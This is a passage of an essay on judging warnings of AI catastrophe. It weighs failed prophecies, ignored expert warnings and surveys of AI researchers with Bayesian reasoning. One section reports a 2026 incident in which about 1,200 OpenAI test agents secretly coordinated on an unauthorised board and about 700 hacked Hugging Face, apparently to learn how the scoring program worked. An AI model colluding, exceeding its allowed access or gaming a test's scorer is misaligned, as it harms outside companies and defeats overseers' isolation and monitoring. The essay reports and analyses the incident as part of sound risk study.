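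The share of false alarms is 42% in one count and about 5% in the other, so the result depends heavily on definitions. Both counts cover dangers that scientists could later measure in patients, animals or crops. They give some reason to take scientists' warnings as a group seriously, but neither includes a forecast of human extinction, so neither can replace the figure of 0 in 200.

### Nobody can record a success

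In *Apocalypse now?*, a study of climate catastrophe forecasts, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) noted that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". If one of the 200 forecasts of extinction had been correct, nobody would be here to compile the list. Anyone who counts such forecasts will find that they have all failed, whether the danger over the centuries was tiny or considerable. The perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for, say, forecasts of bank collapses.

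The reply that nobody would be left to record a correct doomsday prediction works only for forecasts in which everybody dies. The famines that Ehrlich expected would have left survivors to record them, and there is no such record. Some AI catastrophe arguments end with people alive but permanently disempowered, and those people could notice that the forecast had come true. The reply also does little to defend the religious prophecies, because there was never good reason to think that people survived them by luck.

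Lesser disasters also leave evidence. If civilisation had often come close to extinction, history should contain many events that killed a third or a half of humanity. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Thirty Years' War and the Second World War each killed about 7% of Europe's population, and closer to 40% in the worst-hit regions. These terrible losses still fell far short of extinction. After a near miss, such as a laboratory losing and regaining control of an AI system, the people involved can report what happened, and outsiders can learn from a series of such incidents or from their absence.

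Past wars and plagues show that ordinary disasters rarely approach extinction, but they are a poor guide to how a system more capable than people would behave. The technology did not exist at the time, and there were no smaller disasters of that kind until recently.

### Harmless so far

Some doubters point to a more recent record with AI. In an essay against what he calls the generalised anti-caution argument, Alexander imagines people saying that the worriers panicked about systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then about 10²⁴, and are now panicking about 10²⁵, though the first two proved safe. He thinks this shows very little. Years of wrong predictions that Fidel Castro was about to die did not show that he would never die. A doctor who gives a patient steadily larger doses of a new drug can't infer from the first safe doses that the next is safe.

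Safe steps are evidence that there is no threshold for harm, but they do not necessarily make the next step safer. Suppose a doctor plans ten increasing doses and is 90% sure that one of them will be the first to do harm, with each equally likely. After five safe doses, the chance that any of the remaining five is harmful has fallen from 90% to about 82%. But the chance that the very next dose is harmful has risen from 9%, the figure for the first dose, to about 16%, because the danger, if it exists, now lies in fewer doses.

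Commenters on Astral Codex Ten found the weak point in Alexander's comparison. Everybody already knows that Castro is mortal and that any drug is harmful in a large enough dose, but whether AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability is disputed. A doctor who initially saw only a 5% chance of harm somewhere in the ten doses should lower that to about 2.6% after five safe ones, while the chance for the next dose stays at about 0.5%. Alexander's point is therefore strongest for people who already agree with him. Another commenter asked for named examples of failed forecasts of AI danger. People can easily mistake a warning that AI would be dangerous at some point for a warning that the latest model would be.

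Doubters have a fair complaint in return. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, who still held at 90 that he had only got the dates wrong. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster gives up his reason for expecting it to end. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates.

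A forecaster can answer Brand by spreading his probability over time. One commenter imagines someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. One day without the event should barely change his estimate, but after 990 such days it should be down to about 50%. A forecaster who refuses to say even roughly when he expects the danger never has to lower his estimate, so his listeners learn nothing from the fact that it has stayed high.

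Forecasts with modest probabilities need similar care. Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5%, so reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would not show that he was wrong. If ten people each warned of a separate danger with a 5% chance, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the disasters happened. With a hundred such warnings, that chance would be under 1%, so if no disaster followed, listeners could reasonably suspect that people who say "5%" about the end of the world mean something much smaller.

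### From 0.5% upwards

Predictions of a new world have a success rate of 0%, and doubters sometimes end their argument there. But that rate cannot be used as a probability, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. A person who started from zero would not change her mind even if an AI system had already taken over the power grid. Laplace's 0.5% is also very low, but evidence can raise it.

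Raising an estimate of catastrophe from 0.5% to 5%, the median answer in Grace's survey, takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 10. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of a little over 2 each would be enough. Reaching 50% takes a ratio of about 200, so someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not needs far stronger evidence to convince others. Plausible stories of doom should count for little, because the record of failed predictions is full of them. Experiments on whether capable systems resist shutdown can count for more, because nobody could have run an equivalent test on those predictions.

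Halima's doubt is therefore a sensible place to begin. If she learns that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, she should ask how much more likely such an attack would be if Carlsmith's fourth premise were true than if it were false. She may decide that it would be hardly any more likely, because people had set those agents a hacking task in a test, and keep her estimate near 0.5%. But she cannot answer that question from the record of the two hundred failed prophets, because none of their predictions were about software.

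## Warnings that scientists ignored, and how they turned out

People who worry about AI can answer the list of failed prophecies with a list of experts who were ignored. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, became interested in such people after noticing how often investigators of a disaster find an expert who predicted it. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, he mentions a diplomat who foresaw the rise of ISIS, a seismologist who warned about the Fukushima nuclear plant and an accountant who warned that Bernie Madoff's investment fund would collapse.

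Clarke's investigators start from disasters, so they can learn how often an expert warned of one, but not how often experts warn of disasters that never come. A listener needs both rates to judge a new warning. If an expert warns of 95% of the disasters that happen and 60% of the equally conceivable ones that don't, a warning has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

### The warnings nobody remembers

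A fair record would sort warnings by whether the responsible officials or scientists acted on them, and by whether the danger was real:

| | Danger real | Danger not real, or never came |
|---|---|---|
| They acted | CFCs and the ozone layer (1974) | Swine flu (1976) |
| They did not act | Asbestos dust (1898), nuclear chain reactions (1934), the shuttle *Challenger*'s seals (1986) | New Madrid earthquake (1990), MMR vaccine and autism (1998) |

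Few people remember the warnings in the bottom right-hand cell, because nobody acted and nothing happened. Suppose experts have ignored 1,000 warnings, of which 20 were right. If later writers recall 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, their lists will contain 18 that came true and about 10 that didn't. Even if every case were described accurately, a reader would conclude that about 65% of ignored warnings are right, when the real figure is 2%.

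Ralph Gonzalez, commenting on Clarke's article, wrote that he could start a blog for every major city in the world and forecast a severe economic downturn in each. He would be right about a few cities, but that would not make him a genius. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes the same point about real forecasters. Clarke and his co-author praise someone who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but the reviewer, who invests for a living, says that thousands of similarly competent people try to attract attention with warnings about some company. He ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones.

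Warnings that people act on are also hard to sort, because if little goes wrong, either the warning was mistaken or the precautions worked. Before 2000, programmers repaired computers that might have failed when the date changed, and little went wrong. Bayesian Investor lists the Y2K bug as a failed warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes optimists who cite it as a danger that people fixed in time. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that researchers looking for needless precautions named it as a case worth examining.

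"They did not act" can also describe both rejecting a warning that scientists have examined and failing to act on one that nobody has examined. For example, health agencies kept recommending the MMR vaccine after a study of 12 children suggested a link with autism, but researchers also tested the claim in large studies. They found no association, as Hansen and Tickner recount, and most of the researchers behind the original study withdrew their support for it.

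### What Rutherford denied

Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford dismissing chain reactions just before Szilard thought of one is more complicated than Astral Codex Ten makes it sound. Rutherford spoke at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, he warned that looking to changes in atoms for a source of power was "the merest moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers much the same two days later. In another version he speaks only of the means and knowledge then available, and in yet another he doubts that people will ever control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. None of these versions mentions a chain reaction, which nobody had yet proposed for atomic nuclei. Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, in which physicists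 fired particles at a target, mostly missed, and used far more energy than they released, but he was wrong to generalise from them.

Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. While he waited at a red light in London, it occurred to him that if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. Rincón Educativo's *Leó Szilárd conceives the idea of the nuclear chain reaction* gives the usual date, 12 September. Years later, Szilard was unsure whether the meeting had taken place in August, September or October.

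Szilard also did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, because a wrong published figure for the mass of helium made it look unstable. In spring 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and knew what the idea might lead to. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, which he thought would cost about £2,000. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Michael Polanyi, who later defended physicists for ignoring Rayleigh's hydrogen atoms, did think the experiment was worth doing.

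German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and a team in Chicago produced a chain reaction four years later. Szilard's colleagues had good reason to doubt beryllium but no comparable reason to think that all 92 elements would fail, and finding out would have cost only £2,000. Blackett's remark, as Szilard told it, was about what English funders would tolerate, not the physics.

*Atomic Transmutation* also describes a dispute in which Rutherford had the strange idea. In 1907 Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of his day, doubted the evidence that one element could turn into another. Sir Oliver Lodge wrote to *The Times* suggesting that Kelvin would change his mind if he read the evidence. Kelvin replied that he had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and remained unconvinced. Lodge had wrongly assumed that Kelvin disagreed because he hadn't engaged with the evidence,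 and worried writers can easily make the same mistake about AI researchers. Kelvin was still wrong about transmutation, even though he had read Rutherford's book.

### Dust and rubber seals

The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. He added that the disease was now less likely because employers were taking more trouble over dust, but this reassurance was based on hearsay.

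Government investigators first surveyed asbestos workers thoroughly in the late 1920s and found lung disease in about a quarter of those they examined. Britain regulated the dust in its factories in 1931 and banned asbestos completely in 1999. By then, edie reports, asbestos had caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. For thirty years doctors' silence about asbestos had been very weak evidence of safety, because hardly any of them were examining the people who breathed it.

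Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, did get to present their concerns. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to 18°F overnight. Roger Boisjoly had inspected the rockets from the previous coldest launch and seen that hot gas had blown past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls trying to persuade managers not to launch below 53°F.

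NASA's managers challenged the evidence in a telephone conference that evening. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the engineers' case looked weak because they sent the same data they had earlier used to support launches, and because gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the data were "not totally conclusive" but suggested that things were "going in the wrong direction". Thiokol's managers conferred privately, where one told another to take off his engineering hat, and reversed the recommendation. The next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

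The managers had correctly said that the data were inconclusive, but that was partly because everyone had looked at incomplete data. The engineers compared only the flights with seal damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Across all the earlier flights, the seals had suffered heat damage on all four launched at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

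The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know the engineers still opposed the launch, and judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Some managers below them had heard the warning but demanded more proof. The Commission also concluded that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk. We cannot tell from this case how often NASA's managers overruled worried engineers and nothing went wrong, and without that number nobody can say how seriously they should have taken a typical objection.

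### An earthquake and an epidemic

Iben Browning, a business consultant and climatologist from New Mexico, forecast a 50-50 chance of a major earthquake around 3 December 1990 in the New Madrid zone, which runs through Missouri and neighbouring states. St. Louis Public Radio (2008) gives the predicted magnitude as 6.5 to 7.5 on the Richter scale. According to Science Musings (1990), he argued that the Sun and Moon would line up with the Earth while the Moon was unusually close, straining faults that had long been quiet.

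Few people with relevant expertise believed Iben Browning's prediction of a 1990 earthquake in New Madrid, Missouri, but the press publicized it without waiting for their assessment. Indiana University's *How the media covered the “earthquake”* traces the excitement to a Memphis newspaper item of November 1989, which described Browning as a scientist who had correctly predicted that October's San Francisco earthquake. Some schools and factories closed, and families left the area. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reproduces an advertisement for videotapes of interviews with him. On the predicted day, "The ground didn't even quiver," according to Martello's *Seismologists Grumble About "Quack" Quake Predictions*.

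The absence of an earthquake was only modest evidence against Browning's method, because a 50% forecast fails half the time even when it is right. A listener who gave the method a 10% chance of working should have lowered that only to about 5%. Stronger evidence was available beforehand. If such earthquakes strike the zone about once a century, the chance of one in any given five days is about 1 in 7,300, and Browning's 50% was more than 3,000 times higher. An ad hoc group of earthquake scientists rejected the forecast in 1990 after examining his reasoning and finding no support for such a claim. A resident who relied on them did better than one who relied on the newspapers. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, the forecast did leave people in the region better prepared for earthquakes.

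The 1976 swine flu alarm came from experts in the relevant field. Hansen and Tickner describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu resembling the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. One died after a forced march. As far as scientists knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in 1977. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people were vaccinated and the programme caused some deaths, but the epidemic never came.

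One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed his idea, apparently because some members thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. He was right, but lists of ignored experts seldom include doubters like him.

The officials may still have made a reasonable decision. The 1957 epidemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a loss of that size and had no side effects, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of an epidemic exceeded about 2%. So it can be right to act on a warning even if the predicted disaster never happens, just as it is sensible to buy fire insurance even if no fire occurs.

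### How to recognise a Cassandra

In 2017 Clarke and R. P. Eddy published *Warnings*, a book that tries to distinguish good warnings from bad ones in advance. They call an ignored expert who turns out to be right a Cassandra, after the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke explains that they judge a warning under four headings:

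1. The warner should be a recognised expert who works from data, has usually never predicted a disaster before and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm.
2. The decision makers may fail to act because nobody is clearly in charge, because they have other plans or because they do not understand the evidence.
3. The danger may be hard to believe in because it is complex, enormous, ridiculous-sounding or unprecedented.
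4. The critics may dispute the warner's data, or they may reject the warning out of hand.

Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors that Clarke and Eddy leave to an analyst's subjective judgment. Many of these factors help explain why people ignore a warning, but they do not show that it is true. Decision makers, for example, have other plans whether or not the danger is real. Scientists also rejected Velikovsky out of hand, so a similar response to another warning is weak evidence of whether it is true.

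The criteria for the warner are more useful, but they give mixed results on the cases above. Browning fails because he was not an earthquake expert, and Boisjoly passes. But the flu specialists of 1976 also pass easily, and Szilard does badly because in early 1934 he had no standing in nuclear physics and his best candidate for a chain reaction rested on a wrong measurement. When Bayesian Investor applied the criteria to the warnings about Madoff, he concluded that he would have given them fairly low priority, although Madoff was running one of the largest frauds in history.

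Clarke offers a better test in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. He says genuine Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, and the experts can't. The test is not useful if other experts have declined to examine the evidence. *Warnings* also contains no count of the warners who passed the test and were mistaken.

### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency studied ignored warnings to help governments act sooner. Its 2001 volume contains 14 case studies of hazards. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but received none they thought suitable. In the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the agency explains that advisers helped choose the topics, and that most of the cases were warnings governments had failed to act on. The authors had already studied their cases extensively,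 and other experts reviewed the chapters. The volume is good evidence of how authorities can fail to act, but its editors did not draw a random sample of warnings.

The second volume tried to fill the gap with the review by Hansen and Tickner, who accepted only four of 88 supposed false alarms as genuine. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, and only then individual papers. To accept a case, they required at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist.

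Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers. Their count cannot support that as a general claim about warnings, because it left out alarms on which no government had acted, and those belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. The false alarms also had to pass a strict test, whereas editors picked the neglected dangers.

### AI as an unfinished case

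The Los Angeles Times dates the original debates about superhuman AI to online forums in the 1990s, but the prominent mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem of control in the journal *Science* in 1960. He warned that learning machines might act too fast for people to intervene, and might pursue the purpose people had given them rather than the one they really wanted. A machine trained on war games, for example, might seek victory by the rules of the game even if that ruined the country using it.

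Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or ones it had derived from those by the programmer's rules. Samuel had read Wiener and answered him, so his response counts as disagreement.

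In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought such a machine would probably arrive before 2000, so he was wrong about the date. In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. Its members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they recommended more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems. Their published summary gives little of their reasoning, so outsiders can tell that these experts discussed the question but not how good their reasons were.

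People remember Wiener and Good partly because AI became important, just as they remember Szilard because of the bomb. The early warnings are therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but we can now test the reasons people gave for dismissing them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attackers' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

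This attack does the most damage to the argument that AI will only do what it is told. People told the agents to do well on a test, and nobody told them to break into another company. A defender of Samuel could reply that the attack was a subsidiary intention, which the agents derived from the goal people had set. That is probably right, but it is not reassuring, because Wiener warned about harmful steps that a machine takes towards a goal people gave it. Samuel may still be right about where a machine's goals come from, but it does not follow that there is nothing to fear.

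The attack also weakens the assumption that developers can isolate such systems and watch them closely. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, but the company did not learn until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The attack does not refute other reasons for dismissal. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times argue that even a very strong AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, and that people fix problems as they emerge. The attack does not contradict the first claim. OpenAI's response gives the second some support, because the company contained the agents, promised stronger monitoring and temporarily paused the training of a powerful model. The attack also provides almost no evidence about whether AI could improve itself explosively, or whether many systems with different goals would act together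 against humanity.

Likelihood ratios can express the difference. Suppose such an attack was ten times as likely if capable agents often take harmful steps nobody asked for as it was if they rarely do. Someone who saw a 20% chance that agents often take such steps should raise it to about 71%. But if the attack was only one and a half times as likely in a world heading for permanent human disempowerment as in one where humans will keep control, a 5% estimate of catastrophe should rise only to about 7%.

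The *Los Angeles Times* reports a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026. The mistake with the shuttle data is easy to repeat when interpreting this rise, because companies also used far more agents that year and newspapers do not report the runs in which agents stayed within their limits. Determining whether agents are becoming harder to control requires the number of incidents per run, at comparable levels of capability and supervision.

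The people giving the warnings have also changed. When Clarke and Eddy included AI among seven possible future catastrophes, their chapter presented the concerns of Yudkowsky, who lacked the formal standing they looked for in a warner. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Both are recognised experts, as the flu specialists were in 1976.

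A researcher who dismissed the danger in 2009 because software only follows instructions should look again, because that reason no longer holds. One who thinks people could always switch off a dangerous system can keep that view for now, since OpenAI did contain its agents. He should say in advance what would change his mind, such as a system that its developers tried and failed to stop.

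## What surveys show about who has studied the arguments

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review called "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had polled 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, senior researchers whom the society has honoured, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

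Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In the same magazine that November, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, while his headline was about whether it would be dangerous. Fellows who expected it in forty years would have ticked the same box whether they dreaded it or looked forward to it.

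The Fellows who answered "never" rejected something the catastrophe argument needs, though the poll doesn't show whether they had read Bostrom. For the larger group, who answered "more than 25 years", another survey from 2016 supports Dafoe and Russell. AI Impacts, the research group for which Katja Grace surveys AI researchers, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, so a typical respondent would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Yet the median respondent also gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

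### Five amounts of thought

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round. They emailed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. The invitation reached 18,459 people, and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

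The survey included a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers criticisms of the survey, lists the five possible answers and the example that explained each:

| Answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
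| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Of the four invented researchers, Pete would tick "very little", Halima "a little" and Ruth one of the top two answers. Oskar, who once read a summary, could tick "a little" or "a moderate amount". But the question covers all social impacts, so an economist who has spent years studying how clever machines might affect wages could tick "a great deal" without having heard of instrumental convergence. Someone who read Carlsmith's report over a weekend and rejected it might tick only "a moderate amount". So the 10.3% is only a rough guide to how many researchers have engaged with an AI catastrophe argument.

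Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

Grace uses this result to defend the survey. If worried people had been especially likely to respond and had raised the headline figure, leaving out everyone who had thought much about the subject should lower it, and it does not. This is a good reply to that criticism, but the result is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know how large the danger is, because people who had barely considered the question produced the same headline figure, 5%, as the whole sample. They know a lot about how AI systems work, so their guess may be worth something, but it is still an unexamined opinion.

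A table in the paper's appendix shows a much larger gap. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The table cannot be right as printed. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. The percentages would also put about 1,000 people from the two groups above 10%, but only about 1,030 respondents in the whole survey gave 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody who had thought "a moderate amount". The medians of 9% and 5% for extinction are a safer basis for comparison.

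### When everyone has to give a number

Only one question was compulsory. Respondents had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Everyone who saw this question answered it, because the survey would not continue otherwise. About 95% answered one of the separate, optional questions about extinction.

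Oskar has no view on whether AI could disempower humanity. If he puts 20% in each of the five boxes, the survey records him as seeing a one in five chance of something like extinction. He is more likely to put most of his points in the middle boxes and a few at each end, which would make his recorded chance 5% or 10%. Academics' median answers, from best outcome to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. A mildly hopeful person with no firm opinion might answer in much the same way. The academics may still have had opinions, but readers of the results cannot tell which of them did.

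If abstainers have to give a number, their answers alone can determine the median. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers have no view and write 5%. The median is then 5% whatever the other 40 write, even if all 40 have studied the arguments and put the danger at 90%. The mean depends on the other 40 answers too, but a few very high answers can pull it up, which is partly why the compulsory question produced a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes but a mean of 9%.

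Some critics doubt that people who write 5% mean 5%. In an experiment by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, and that, as far as she knows, nobody else has found so large an effect. Her reply is convincing for people who had a tiny probability in mind, but less so for Oskar, who had none in mind until he filled in the form.

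In a smaller survey, respondents could say that they were abstaining. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that people know far too little to make an estimate. Readers can count this third group separately, which they cannot do with the thousands of answers to the AI Impacts question.

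Some of AI Impacts' other questions come closer to the steps of the argument. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. That trait is close to Carlsmith's fourth premise, and the doubt is about how machines will behave, so an outsider learns more from it than from a general opinion about doom. But answers often varied widely, and the question covered only the next twenty years.

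Another group read a short summary of Russell's worry that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of these respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though as a group they did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind. A researcher can believe that most worried people misunderstand AI and still see a real danger, so this answer resembles Field's "overstated".

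### The median doubles

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents' median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

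A small shift in answers doubled the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three wordings of the extinction question, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half answer 10% or above. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, which might account for part of the shift.

How much an outsider should learn from the rise depends on who raised their estimates. If people who had studied the arguments became more worried, the arguments or the behaviour of recent systems may have convinced them. If most of those who became more worried had thought little about the subject, they may have been reacting to the news, which the outsider has also read.

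The expected date for machines that can do every task had moved much further, from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the fourth. A Fellow who was relaxed in 2016 only because he thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away has lost most of that reason, if he trusts the forecast. But the forecast is shaky. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the 50% date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests many respondents had not thought hard about at least one of the questions. If answers about dates depend this much on the wording, answers about extinction may be no more reliable.

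Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its list.

### Who knows the terms

Field measured knowledge more directly in his survey. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and estimates that 10% responded. They rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence (70% among academics), and 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, the general difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

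Another often-quoted number from the paper is misleading. The abstract says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. A further 16% or so knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term but knew nothing more. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

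Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. Of Field's experts, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard of it. The term means choosing a model by making its average error on the training data as small as possible, which is roughly what people who train neural networks do every day. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of the sample did not know the usual term for one argument for this claim. So fewer than 63% may be unfamiliar with the idea. Conversely, someone who knows the term well may not have weighed Carlsmith's six premises, so fewer than 21% may have engaged with a full catastrophe argument.

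Field found that people who knew more were more concerned. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Familiarity therefore accounted statistically for about 5% of the variation in agreement. Answers to other questions showed the same pattern. Of those who knew the term scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

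Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of some people in his sample, but 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well still thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. These people are the most likely to be like Ruth.

A handful of safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, could also account for most of Field's result. They were 9.3% of the people who gave their occupation, and there seem to have been only seven of them, because their average ratings, such as 1.57, 1.86 and 4.29, are all whole numbers divided by seven. They scored far below everyone else on the question of whether people overstate the risks, and they presumably knew instrumental convergence very well. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4,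 the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

Field also asked his respondents to read a short passage and then rate the statements again.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

Field's results suggest that doubters do not know the arguments. The AI Impacts results from Grace and her colleagues suggest that having thought about the subject hardly matters, since the median is 5% both for people who had thought little about it and for the whole sample. Much of the conflict arises because the whole sample includes the people who had thought little. The median is 9% among people who had thought a lot, so the difference between them and those who had thought little is in the same direction as Field's.

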